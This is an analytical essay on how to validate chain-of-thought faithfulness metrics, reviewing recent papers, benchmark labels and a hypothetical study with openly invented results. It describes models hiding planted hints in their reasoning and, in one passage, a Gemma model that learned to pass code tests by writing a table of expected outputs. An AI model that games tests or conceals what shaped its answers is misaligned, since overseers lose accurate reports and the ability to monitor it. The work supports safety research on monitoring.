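Some researchers validate a new metric by checking whether it ranks models in the order they already expect. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) took its expected order from a hint test. Two models answered difficult science questions, and the researchers kept the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Four judge models decided whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so a valid metric should rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

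The metrics test three properties. A chain is sufficient if it settles the answer, complete if the prompt adds nothing about the answer once the chain is known, and necessary if the answer depends on it. To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the chain to a separate model and record how uncertain it remains about the answer. For completeness and necessity, they have two kinds of metric. One hides the prompt or the chain from the model while it answers and measures the change in its answer probabilities. For necessity, this is

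$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{KL}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

where $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the chain, $A$ the answer, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The other kind uses gradients, and asks what share of the answer's sensitivity falls on the words of the chain:

$$\text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

where $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ are the answer's total sensitivity to the words of the prompt, the chain and the answer itself. A matching metric, Grad-DE, gives the share that falls on the prompt, where a low value is better.

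The uncertainty metric and both gradient metrics ranked the two models in the expected order. KL-Nec ranked them in the reverse order, and the difference was statistically significant. Jia and colleagues concluded that KL-Nec does not reliably show which model is more faithful, and made the gradient metrics their main measure. They also found that the corresponding metric for completeness depended strongly on how uncertain the model was about its answer.

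The reversal was worth reporting, but it may not show a flaw in KL-Nec. Jia and colleagues describe the three properties as logically independent, so a model could be more open about hints and still need its chain less. This is likely on the hinted questions because the prompt already contains the hinted answer, and a model that openly follows the hint might give the same answer with its chain hidden. A low KL-Nec would then be correct because the chain was not necessary.

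For a similar reason, the successes are weak evidence. With only two models, a metric unrelated to faithfulness would still rank them correctly half the time. The significance tests show that the models differ on each metric but not why, and the models also differ in size and training. The two gradient metrics also aren't separate successes. They add up to 1, apart from the share that falls on the answer itself, so when one ranks the models correctly, the other almost has to.

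Chain length could produce the same result. Ignoring the answer, if every word mattered equally, an 800-word chain after a 200-word prompt would have a Grad-Nec of 0.80, and a 3,200-word chain after the same prompt would have 0.94. A model that writes longer chains would therefore look more faithful. Dividing by the number of words, or comparing chains of similar length, would show how much of the difference remains after accounting for length.

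Later experiments in the same paper give better evidence because they compare versions of one model. Jia and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to repair faulty code, rewarding it for passing tests it could see. The model learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. They trained one version the standard way and four others, each with a different change meant to route information through the chain. Three of the changes made the chains disclose the cheating much more often. The fourth, which only blocked part of the training signal, did not. Grad-DE was correctly lower for the three successful versions than for the other two.

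A metric is less likely to sort five versions into the right two groups by luck than to order two models correctly. The change that failed is also useful evidence, because a metric that improved after any such training would have improved there too. The test is still partly circular, because the changes were designed to weaken the direct path from prompt to answer, which Grad-DE measures. The criterion is also still disclosure, so the experiments show that gradient metrics agree with one kind of hint test, which is closer to convergent validity than to a check against known reasoning.

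### Planting information the model must not mention

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) makes a more specific prediction. Its metric starts from a graph, drawn by a language model, of which steps in a chain logically support which later steps. It then measures how much the model's prediction of each step, and of the answer, depends on the steps that support it ($D_2$) and on the remaining earlier steps ($D_1$). The unfaithfulness score is

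$$\text{Unfaith} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

and Liu and colleagues calculate it for the answer alone and for the whole chain.

To create unfaithful chains, they added private information to the prompt and told the model that it could use this information but must not acknowledge it. In one condition, the prompt gave the model's own earlier answer and said that an expert thought it correct. This should make the answer less faithful but not the steps before it. In another, the prompt gave an outline of the solution, which should affect the whole chain. The scores for their largest model, in percent, were:

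| Dataset | Score for | Original prompt | Endorsed answer | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| MATH | Whole chain | 17.7 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.9 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole chain | 19.7 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole chain | 26.0 | 24.2 | 32.8 |

The endorsed answer raised the answer score on every dataset and never raised the whole-chain score. The outline raised the whole-chain score on every dataset, and raised the answer score less than the endorsement did. A metric that reacted only to longer or stranger prompts would not produce this pattern, so the experiment also offers some discriminant evidence. The outline's effect was clear only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts. On Omni-MATH-2 it was 0.8 points, and the standard error of each average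 was more than 0.4.

Uncertainty probably doesn't explain the rise in the answer scores. Liu and colleagues found that model confidence tends to be lower for answers with higher unfaithfulness scores, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. But an expert's endorsement should raise a model's confidence in its answer, which would lower the score.

A bigger concern is that the ratio can rise either because $D_1$ rises or because $D_2$ falls. $D_2$ probably falls when the prompt already contains the answer, since the model then has less need of its own steps. If $D_1$ stays at 0.03 while $D_2$ drops from 0.97 to 0.49, the score goes from 3% to nearly 6%, about the same increase as in the table. The score would still be responding to the planted answer, but it would rise because the model relied less on its reasoning, not because it relied on steps the chain presents as irrelevant. Reporting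 $D_1$ and $D_2$ separately for each prompt would show which of them changed.

Liu and colleagues also can't be sure that the endorsement made the chains unfaithful. The expert endorsed an answer that the model had already reached without help, so the model may have solved the problem again and ignored the expert. In a third condition, the prompt said that the expert thought the earlier answer was wrong, and the researchers looked at cases in which the model changed its answer. The planted information very probably had an effect in those cases, and both scores rose, as predicted. But all of these results are differences between averages, and shifts of two or three points don't show that the score could identify the individual chains that conceal something. Showing that would require a diagnosticity or an AUROC calculated on the same prompts.

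## Whether scores track faithfulness or correctness, length and wording

In most cases where researchers know a model's true reasoning, they planted a fact or a hint, or built an artificial task. To test metrics on ordinary chains of thought, they have mostly used human labels. These labels also let them look for discriminant evidence by checking whether a faithfulness score mainly reflects something else, such as a correct answer, a long chain or fluent prose. The bias benchmark BBQ had a similar problem, because its accuracy score behaved more like a reasoning test than a bias test.

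### Labels for ordinary chains of thought

For FaithCoT-Bench, Shen and colleagues gave 378 questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology to four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two experts first labeled the resulting chains independently, marking whether each was faithful, how confident they were and which steps were at fault. They then discussed the doubtful cases, drew up their list of eight visible signs of unfaithfulness and checked each other's labels against it. The kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 measures their agreement after this process, so it is almost certainly higher than agreement between two people working independently.

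The experts had written instructions to ignore whether the answer was correct, and a chain with mistakes could count as faithful. They counted a chain as unfaithful if it justified an answer chosen beforehand (42% of unfaithful cases) or if its steps had gaps, contradictions or no real connection to the answer (58%).

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* objects that people cannot see the computation they are judging, so human labels may be "methodologically unsound" however convincing they seem. One of the benchmark's examples supports this. Asked to name an ethnic group where people love dancing, a model compared the options in order and chose the Irish, while the official answer was that no group consists entirely of people who love dancing. The experts labeled the chain unfaithful because it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", but nothing in the text shows when the model settled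 on its answer.

Shen and colleagues' defense, that unfaithful reasoning often leaves visible traces, holds for some chains. In another example, the question asks for the surname of a man called Bernie. The model deduces in its chain that the answer must start with "Bernie", which would rule out "Goetz", and then answers "Goetz", so the deduction did not lead to the answer. Although readers can sometimes detect unfaithful reasoning this way, they cannot confirm that a chain is faithful. The objection is therefore most serious for the "faithful" labels and for guesses about when the model decided on its answer.

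### Which detectors match the labels

Shen and colleagues compared eleven detection methods with the experts' labels. Averaging their published kappas for the logic and algebra questions gives:

| Method | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Judge model, whole chain | 0.50 |
| Judge model, step by step | 0.30 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.26 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.13 |
| Removing steps | 0.09 |
| Early answering | 0.05 |
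| Random labels | −0.05 |
| Fluency of the text | −0.05 |
| Rise in the answer's probability along the chain | −0.13 |

The fluency and probability rows cover only the two open models. Random labels reached −0.15 for one model, so small differences mean little.

The fluency result is good discriminant evidence for the labels. If the experts had merely marked down awkward prose, a measure of the text's predictability should have matched their labels better than chance, and it did not. The labels are also not just a record of mistakes, because the judge model that looks for errors step by step did worse than the one that assessed whether the chain as a whole reflected the model's reasoning.

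The judge models' lead over the other methods is harder to interpret, because some of their agreement with the experts probably comes from using the same method. The judges read the same text as the experts, and the benchmark's prompt for judging faithfulness describes the same two categories of unfaithfulness. The adding-mistakes test doesn't share this method with the experts, so it could measure faithfulness as well as the judges do despite its lower kappa.

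### Knowing only that the answer is wrong

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, asked how well someone could predict the labels without reading the chains at all, knowing only whether each answer was right. They used a later release of FaithCoT-Bench, in which 1,303 chains have a label of this kind:

| | Labeled faithful | Labeled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
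|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 | 45% |

About 69% of the unfaithful chains end in a wrong answer, and 71% of the faithful ones end in a right answer. The AUROC of a yes-or-no predictor is the average of these two shares, so using answer correctness to predict faithfulness gives about 0.70. Angdembay and colleagues report 0.696 on the 633 chains for which they could compute every metric.

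None of the algorithmic metrics clearly beat this figure. The best reached 0.651, which is within the margin of error of 0.696, and only after the researchers reversed its scale because its scores ran in the wrong direction. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, did better, with 0.782 on all the labeled chains. It had no access to the correct answers, but its scores also predicted which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.684.

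The strength of the link depends on the version of the data. The paper that introduced FaithCoT-Bench reports 1,183 chains, and only 52% of the unfaithful ones end in a wrong answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.64 instead of 0.70 by the same calculation. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on their separate analyses of right and wrong answers. They could do these analyses only because they had checked the benchmark's documentation against its data. The documentation reversed the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two groups. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected it.

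### Right and wrong answers separately

Splitting the chains into those with right answers and those with wrong answers is a discriminant test. Correctness does not vary within either group, so it cannot help a metric tell faithful chains from unfaithful ones. A metric that detected only wrong answers would score 0.70 on all the chains together but exactly 0.50 within each group, while one that detected faithfulness should stay above 0.50 in both groups.

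Angdembay and colleagues applied this test to several signals. Step removal deletes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability. Prefix instability measures how much the model's preferences among the answers shift as each step is added. A third signal counts the steps that, according to a separate language model, do not follow from the question and the earlier steps. The AUROCs were:

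| Signal | All chains | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Step removal, as intended | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Unsupported steps | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Number of steps | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The judge model passed in both groups but did worse on wrong answers, and the size of the decline varied by subject. It still scored 0.88 on wrong answers to algebra problems, perhaps because a break in the algebra is easy to see, but only 0.60 on wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions.

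The algorithmic signals have some value on right answers, but none was detectably better than chance on wrong ones. With only 270 chains in that group, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed; the confidence interval for reversed step removal, for example, runs from 0.46 to 0.60. Step removal and prefix instability do separate faithful from unfaithful chains significantly better on right answers than on wrong ones. This is a problem for monitoring, because most of the chains labeled unfaithful have wrong answers.

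Angdembay and colleagues have some evidence that the labels on wrong answers are not mostly noise. If they were, as the objection to human labels would suggest, that could excuse the metrics. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict these labels. For Llama, it reached 0.67 on chains it had not seen. The probe's scores were almost unrelated to the judge model's (correlation 0.05), and an average of the two predicted the labels better than the judge alone. The labels therefore have some relation to the model's internal activity. But that activity also represents the text of the chain, so the probe may be picking up the same visible signs as the experts. For Qwen, the probe did not reliably predict the labels.

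Splitting chains by correctness can also make a metric appear to detect unfaithfulness when it only detects easy questions. A model may answer correctly because it reasoned well or because the question was easy, so among correct answers, the badly reasoned chains will come disproportionately from easy questions. Matching chains on difficulty as well would reduce this risk.

### A metric that runs backwards

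Step removal is close to what many people mean by testing whether a chain matters. For a chain of $T$ steps with answer $a$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|\,P(a \mid \text{chain}) - P(a \mid \text{chain without step } i)\,\big|$$

Unfaithful chains scored higher on average than faithful ones, although a high score is supposed to indicate faithfulness by showing that the answer depends on the steps. The AUROC was therefore 0.349, well below chance. The metric was most misleading when the answer was right, with averages of 0.23 for faithful chains and 0.41 for unfaithful ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also reported below-chance results for perturbation metrics, using tasks whose answers reveal the reasoning.

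Angdembay and colleagues think the metric measures how much the answer depends on the text. A model that has solved a problem can rederive a missing step, so deleting the step changes little. If the model wrote the chain to justify an answer it could not have derived, it cannot fill in the missing step, and the answer becomes less likely.

This account is plausible, but it conflicts with the usual reasoning about such tests, which is that a model that chose its answer in advance should keep it when steps are removed. A simpler explanation is that step removal, like other metrics based on changes in probability, gives low scores when a question is easy for the model and its confidence is high, whether or not the chain is faithful. If the experts mostly labeled chains on easy questions faithful, those chains would score lower than the ones labeled unfaithful for that reason alone. Comparing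 chains for which the model had equal confidence in its answer before writing them would help decide between the two explanations.

The inversion also appeared in a separate set of chains that followed a hint, where step removal scored 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. Angdembay and colleagues concede that this was to be expected. The genuine chains in that set came from problems the model had solved unaided, so it could easily recover a deleted step.

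Under either account, step removal can still be a useful measure of how much an answer relies on its chain, but a low score is not a sign of unfaithfulness.

### Rationalizing on request

Human labels are slow to collect, so Angdembay and colleagues tried two ways of producing unfaithful chains on demand. They checked whether either method produced chains that resembled the ones the experts had labeled.

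In the first, a model either solved a math problem itself or received the correct answer with an instruction to write convincing steps leading to it. A probe told the two kinds of chain apart in all seven models tested, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.81. These probes failed on the human-labeled chains. For Llama, the average AUROC across layers was 0.43 on wrong answers and 0.56 on right ones, and neither was significantly better than chance. Qwen's probe also failed on right answers, the only group with a reported result.

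In the second, they took problems that the model had got wrong and asked them again, adding "I think the answer is" followed by the correct option. They kept the chains that switched to this option without mentioning the hint. Llama's probe, trained on 185 such chains and 428 genuine ones, reached 0.62 on the wrong answers in FaithCoT-Bench, a small but statistically significant effect. On right answers it reached 0.56, which was not significant. Qwen's probe transferred weakly when trained on logic questions but not when trained on math problems, while Llama's showed the reverse.

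The construction that was easier to control had no detectable relation to the human labels, so a metric that catches rationalizations written to order may miss the ones models write unprompted. The positive result for hints is much less secure. All of the hinted chains end in right answers, yet Llama's probe transferred only to chains with wrong answers, and nobody has explained why. Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, since Llama solved 59% of the same problems when asked them once more without it. When the analysis included only problems that Llama failed on both of two repeat attempts, 47 chains remained, and the effect was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

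### The accuracy of whole models

Researchers had already noticed the connection with accuracy when comparing models rather than individual chains of thought. Lanham and colleagues measured unfaithfulness as the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought. In the family of models they tested, this share fell as models grew to 13 billion parameters and then rose again.

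Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a similar pattern in some open models and traced part of it to a trivial cause. Weak models often favor one letter, such as A, whatever the question. They give the same answer with and without a chain, and so look unfaithful. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the measure by the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter after the options have been shuffled:

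$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{share with the same answer, with and without the chain}}{\text{share with the same letter after shuffling}}$$

After this correction, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in unfaithfulness ($R^2 = 0.74$), compared with 2.5% before. More accurate models scored as less faithful. Bentham and colleagues rejected the conclusion that these models are less faithful, and advised against measuring faithfulness by changes in the answer.

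Their advice is sound, but the correction itself produces part of the correlation. On questions with four options, a model that always answers A scores 1/1 = 1, and a model that guesses at random scores 0.25/0.25 = 1. A model that is always right, with or without a chain, follows the correct option when it moves, so it picks the same letter only a quarter of the time and scores 1/0.25 = 4. The corrected measure therefore rises with accuracy even if we know nothing about the chains.

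The uncorrected measure has a milder form of the same problem. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly without a chain of thought and 90% with one, it must answer at least 75% correctly both with and without the chain. Its unfaithfulness score is therefore at least 0.75, however faithful its chains are.

### Length and verbosity

A longer chain has more steps that can look unsupported. In Angdembay and colleagues' data, the count of unsupported steps correlated at 0.86 to 0.89 with the total number of steps. When they used the share of unsupported steps instead, the signal fell to chance for both right and wrong answers, so the count had mostly been measuring length. But for step removal on right answers, the AUROC of the reversed score fell only from 0.67 to 0.64 after they controlled for length, so that score does not mainly measure the number of steps.

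Metrics that check what an explanation mentions are also sensitive to verbosity. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) studies a test that inserts a word into a question and records whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. In one case, a model was asked whether a man sweeping the ground near a building was outdoors. It first assigned a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text didn't settle the question. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", it assigned a 93.8% probability to the answer that the man was outdoors, but its explanation did not mention the color.

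The original version of the test counts only how often explanations mention the words that changed an answer. An explanation that copies out the whole question gets a perfect score, although it gives no information about which words mattered. A later version avoids this by correlating mentions with effects. Siegel and colleagues show that this introduces a different bias. If $h$ is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, $f$ the share of other words that they mention, and $k$ the number of influential words divided by the number of others, then the correlation between mention and influence is

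$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h-f)}{\sqrt{(hk+f)\,\big((1-h)k+(1-f)\big)}}$$

Randomly inserted words seldom matter. On one dataset, only 1.4% of them changed the answer of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. An invented example shows the consequence:

| | Concise explanations | Comprehensive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 40% | 80% |
| Other words mentioned | 10% | 40% |
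| Correlation if 1.4% of words are influential | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Correlation if half of the words are influential | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The last two rows have the same explanations, but the ranking depends on how many of the experimenter's words happened to matter. Siegel and colleagues tested real explanations and found that telling the Qwen model to be concise raised its apparent faithfulness.

Their solution is F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations of five different lengths, plot $h$ against $f$ for each, and take the area under the outer edge of these points as the score. The score would be 0.74 for the two kinds of explanation in the example, and 0.5 for a model that copies out the question. This AUROC measures how well mentions pick out influential words, not how well a metric picks out faithful explanations. It doesn't depend on how rare influential words are, and a model cannot raise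 it just by writing more. A model could still game the score, for instance by learning to mention only adjectives and adverbs, the kinds of word the researchers insert.

Whether verbosity contaminates a score depends on what the score is for. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek et al., 2025) combines faithfulness and verbosity into a score for how easy a model is to monitor. That is reasonable for a safety team, which needs chains of thought to be complete as well as accurate. But a higher combined score is not evidence of greater faithfulness unless the two parts are reported separately.

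### Contamination or a real link

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that faithfulness rose with task accuracy on every metric they used. On the measure Bentham and colleagues examined, more accurate models looked less faithful. Campbell and Fiske's fourth criterion requires the same pattern under every method, and here even the direction of the relationship between accuracy and faithfulness changes. The studies used different models and tasks, but they more likely disagree because they measured different things. Siegel and colleagues distinguish whether an explanation describes the decision from whether the answer depends on the explanation. A capable model's explanations may well describe its decisions better, while its answers depend on them less.

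Some research defines faithfulness in terms of correctness. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) counts a chain as unfaithful if the chain is wrong and the answer is right, or the reverse. A correct chain written after the model has chosen its answer therefore passes as faithful if the answer is also correct.

Where the link is not a matter of definition, a correlation between scores and correctness has two main readings. The metric may be contaminated, so that a right answer raises the score whatever the chain is like. Or faithful chains may really accompany right answers more often, for example because a model that doesn't know the answer has no real reasons to report and invents some. Suppose that a standardized score depends on faithfulness with weight $a$ and directly on correctness with weight $c$, and that faithfulness and correctness correlate at $\rho$. The score then correlates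 with correctness at

$$r = a\rho + c$$

With $a = 0.7$, a correlation of 0.28 between scores and correctness could mean that $\rho = 0.4$ and $c = 0$, so the metric is uncontaminated, or that $\rho = 0$ and $c = 0.28$, so the entire correlation is contamination. No amount of data on scores and correctness alone can distinguish these two cases.

Siegel and colleagues' results could reflect either. They point out that on common-sense questions, an accurate model probably decides for reasons that people would find natural, so an explanation that merely sounds natural will often be faithful. The increase in faithfulness with accuracy may be real on such questions but disappear when a model decides for reasons that its explanations would tend to conceal.

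The human labels in FaithCoT-Bench have the same ambiguity. Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the experts could see whether each answer was right, and someone who knows that an answer is wrong may read its chain more suspiciously. Researchers could measure this by giving annotators the same chains, with a false answer key for a random half. If chains marked as wrong were labeled unfaithful more often, the difference would be contamination, because the chains would be identical. The same experiment would work on judge models.

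Question difficulty could also produce the correlation, even if neither interpretation is true. Shen and colleagues labeled 18% of chains unfaithful on easy logic questions and 38% on hard ones, and models also make more mistakes on hard questions. Sampling many chains from one model on the same question and comparing those with right and wrong answers would remove the effect of difficulty.

To test an algorithmic metric, researchers need chains of known faithfulness, with the same share of right answers among the faithful chains as among the unfaithful ones. The code-word task could supply both faithful chains with wrong answers, where the model miscounts the letters, reports that count and goes to the wrong paragraph, and unfaithful chains with right answers, where it reports a wrong count but still goes to the right paragraph. In a balanced set of such chains $\rho$ is zero, so any correlation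 between a metric's scores and correctness would be contamination.

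## Designing a study that could validate a faithfulness metric

Researchers have tried most of the necessary tests on faithfulness metrics, but not all of them on the same metric. A single study could combine them. The hypothetical study below, with invented results, tests step removal, a metric that deletes the steps in a reasoning chain one at a time.

Step removal is a useful test case because it seems reasonable but has performed poorly so far. Angdembay and colleagues found that it scored unfaithful chains higher than faithful ones. When Shen and colleagues compared it with expert labels on logic questions, kappa was slightly below chance for three of the four models (between −0.08 and −0.03) and 0.15 for the fourth.

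### The claim and the use

Suppose a developer's model answers multiple-choice questions about science and logic, and a reviewer has time to read 5% of its chains of thought. The developer wants to send the reviewer the chains with the lowest step-removal scores. The study would then test whether, among chains this model writes for such questions, a higher score means the answer depended more on the computations the chain describes.

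Under this wording, the metric has to rank chains from a single model and work when nobody knows whether an answer is right. It doesn't have to rank models or work on legal arguments. The claim also doesn't cover omissions, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that step removal can detect a hidden hint.

The researchers should also choose the metric's settings before seeing the data, including what counts as a step and whether high or low scores indicate faithfulness. Otherwise, they could turn an AUROC of 0.35 into 0.65 by reversing the scale.

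### Traits and methods

A full matrix needs traits that every method can measure. Three traits and three methods give nine scores for each chain:

| Trait | Text edits | Attention masking | Judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Delete each step (step removal) | Stop the model from using each step | Rate whether the answer rests on the stated steps |
| Sensitivity to edits | Delete an irrelevant sentence that the researchers added | Stop the model from using that sentence | Estimate how easily an irrelevant remark would change the answer |
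| Reliance on the question | Delete details of the question but keep the chain | Stop the model from using those details when it answers | Rate how far the question settles the answer without the chain |

Plausibility is hard to measure by perturbation, which makes it a poor choice for the second trait. Deleting a step shows how the model's answer changes, not how convincing a reader finds the chain. The researchers could delete steps and record how much a reader's confidence falls, but that is a different method because it perturbs the reader's input instead of the model's. Li and colleagues had this problem with readability, so their matrix could not test the third criterion. Plausibility ratings are still worth collecting as a comparison outside the matrix.

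The methods should share as little as possible. Text edits and masking both affect the answer's probability, which is hard to move when the model is confident, so the masking scores use log-odds. The two judge models come from different developers, and neither is from the model family that generated the chains. Both judges rate all three traits, with a separate prompt for each trait. If two traits correlate much more when the same judge rates both than when different judges rate them, the judges' general impressions are affecting the scores.

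Deletion and masking also both assume that the answer depends on a faithful chain. Their agreement can support the claim that step removal measures reliance on the chain, but a model might rely on a chain that misdescribes its reasoning. The judges don't make this assumption, but they see only the text. The matrix therefore can't replace a test against known reasoning.

### Reliability first

Step removal gives the same score every time on the same chain, so repeating it exactly is uninformative. Its noise comes from arbitrary choices, such as whether a step is a sentence or a line. The researchers can measure this noise by scoring each chain both ways and correlating the results. Sampling a second chain for the same question would not be a retest, because the new chain is a different explanation and may differ in faithfulness.

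Judge models do vary between runs. Li and colleagues excluded theirs for this reason, but averaging several runs is a better response. If one run has reliability $r$ and the errors in different runs are independent, the average of $k$ runs has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If a judge's scores have a reliability of 0.60 on a single run, averaging three runs raises it to 0.82, and averaging six raises it to 0.90. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the judge has in every run. In their study of simulated personalities, Zhang and colleagues averaged three judge calls for each answer and shuffled the questionnaire items between repeats to keep their order from affecting the result.

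### Predictions before data

A researcher can explain almost any pattern of correlations after seeing it. Westen and Rosenthal (2003), in *Quantifying Construct Validity*, proposed writing down the expected correlations first and then scoring how well the observed ones match. Their simpler score, $r_{\text{alerting}}$, is the correlation between the expected and observed values. In their example, a new test of social intelligence should correlate at 0.5 with verbal IQ, 0.4 with skill at reading nonverbal cues, 0.1 with extraversion, −0.1 with a scale of psychopathic traits and −0.4 with a tendency to see others as hostile. The observed correlations, in the same order, are 0.30, 0.10, 0.20, 0.00 and −0.20, which gives an $r_{\text{alerting}}$ of 0.88.

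A good match is possible even if all the observed correlations are tiny. Their second score, $r_{\text{contrast}}$, takes size into account. It starts from a test statistic:

$$Z = \sum_k \lambda_k z_k \sqrt{\frac{N-3}{(1-\bar{r})\,h \sum_k \lambda_k^2}}$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is each predicted correlation minus the average prediction, $z_k$ is the observed correlation after a standard transformation, $N$ is the number of cases, $\bar{r}$ is the median correlation among the comparison measures, and $h$ is a correction that is usually close to 1. Westen and Rosenthal then convert $Z$ to a correlation. When they divided every observed value by ten in a study of personality disorders, the first score stayed at 0.96, while the second fell from 0.80 to 0.10.

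For step removal, the predictions and two invented results might be:

| Correlation of step removal with | Predicted | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, masking | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness, judges | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity, text edits | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity, masking | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Sensitivity, judges | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reliance on the question, text edits | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
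| Reliance on the question, masking | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Reliance on the question, judges | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| $r_{\text{alerting}}$ | | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| $r_{\text{contrast}}$ (if $\bar{r}$ = 0.15) | | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Result A supports the metric. In Result B, step removal correlates most with the other scores from text edits, or at least with sensitivity, so it mostly measures how the model responds to edited text. Result B still gets match scores of 0.44 and 0.30, which someone could present as partial success. The study should therefore report the comparisons between individual correlations, not match scores alone.

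The predictions can also be too easy. Westen and Rosenthal warn that a researcher could predict a correlation of 0.2 with another measure of the same trait and 0.6 with an unrelated trait measured in the same way. If both predictions came true, they would fit the data very well, but the results would show that scores depend more on the method than on the trait. The predictions for step removal avoid this problem by placing both faithfulness correlations above all the others.

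### Units and sample size

The developer wants to rank chains from one model, so the unit of analysis is the chain, and the study calculates correlations separately for each model. Pooling chains from several models would mix in differences between the models. For example, a model that is sensitive to edits might score high on both step removal and masking, which could produce a correlation in the pooled data even if the two scores were unrelated within every model.

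A claim about which models are most faithful would need models as the unit, and then the sample is usually small. The transformation $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, which gives these intervals:

| Correlation | Sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 12 models | 0.16 to 0.90 |
| 0.67 | 53 models | 0.49 to 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 100 independent chains | 0.16 to 0.51 |
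| 0.35 | 1,000 independent chains | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 1,000 chains, ten for each question | about 0.24 to 0.45 |

The top row is Young's comparison of two hint classifiers. Even the 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* would give a wide interval, and the true interval would be wider because many of those models belong to the same families.

Chains about the same question are also not independent. If their scores correlate at $\rho$ and there are $m$ chains for each question, the sample is worth roughly

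$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent chains. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, 1,000 chains are worth about 270, as in the last row. New questions therefore add more information than extra chains for the same ones.

Researchers testing step removal could collect 600 chains from each of three open-weight models, with at most one per question. Half of each model's chains should end in right answers and half in wrong ones. A correlation of 0.35 would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.42 for each model, and 0.25 to 0.45 within each half.

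A confidence interval computed by resampling questions doesn't account for differences between models, even if it is narrow. Sun and colleagues computed such intervals from 500 test questions. Training Llama on pairs of chains ranked by early answering raised its unlearning score on science questions by 0.064 (0.041 to 0.084). The same kind of training lowered Gemma's unlearning score on logic puzzles by 0.066 (0.035 to 0.090), and both intervals exclude zero. Researchers who test three models should report each one separately and limit their conclusions to those three.

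### The analysis

Most importantly, step-removal scores should correlate more strongly with masking scores, another measure of faithfulness, than with text-edit scores, a measure of general sensitivity. To get a confidence interval for the difference between the two correlations, the researchers can draw questions at random with replacement, include every chain about each question drawn, recalculate both correlations and record the difference. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. This bootstrap accounts for both correlations coming from the same chains.

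If the two comparison scores correlate at 0.1, the difference with 600 chains would be about 0.17 in Result A (0.07 to 0.27) and −0.25 in Result B (−0.34 to −0.16). A true difference much smaller than 0.10 would be hard to tell from zero. The same procedure works for every other pair of correlations compared in the Campbell and Fiske criteria.

Measurement error can hide an overlap between two measures, so Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, define discriminant validity by the correlation that remains after correcting for this error. They recommend checking the upper limit of the correlation's 95% confidence interval. They treat a limit below 0.8 as no evidence of a problem, 0.8 to 0.9 as a marginal problem, 0.9 to 1 as a moderate one, and 1 or above as a severe one. They took these cutoffs from common practice and allow researchers to adjust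 them.

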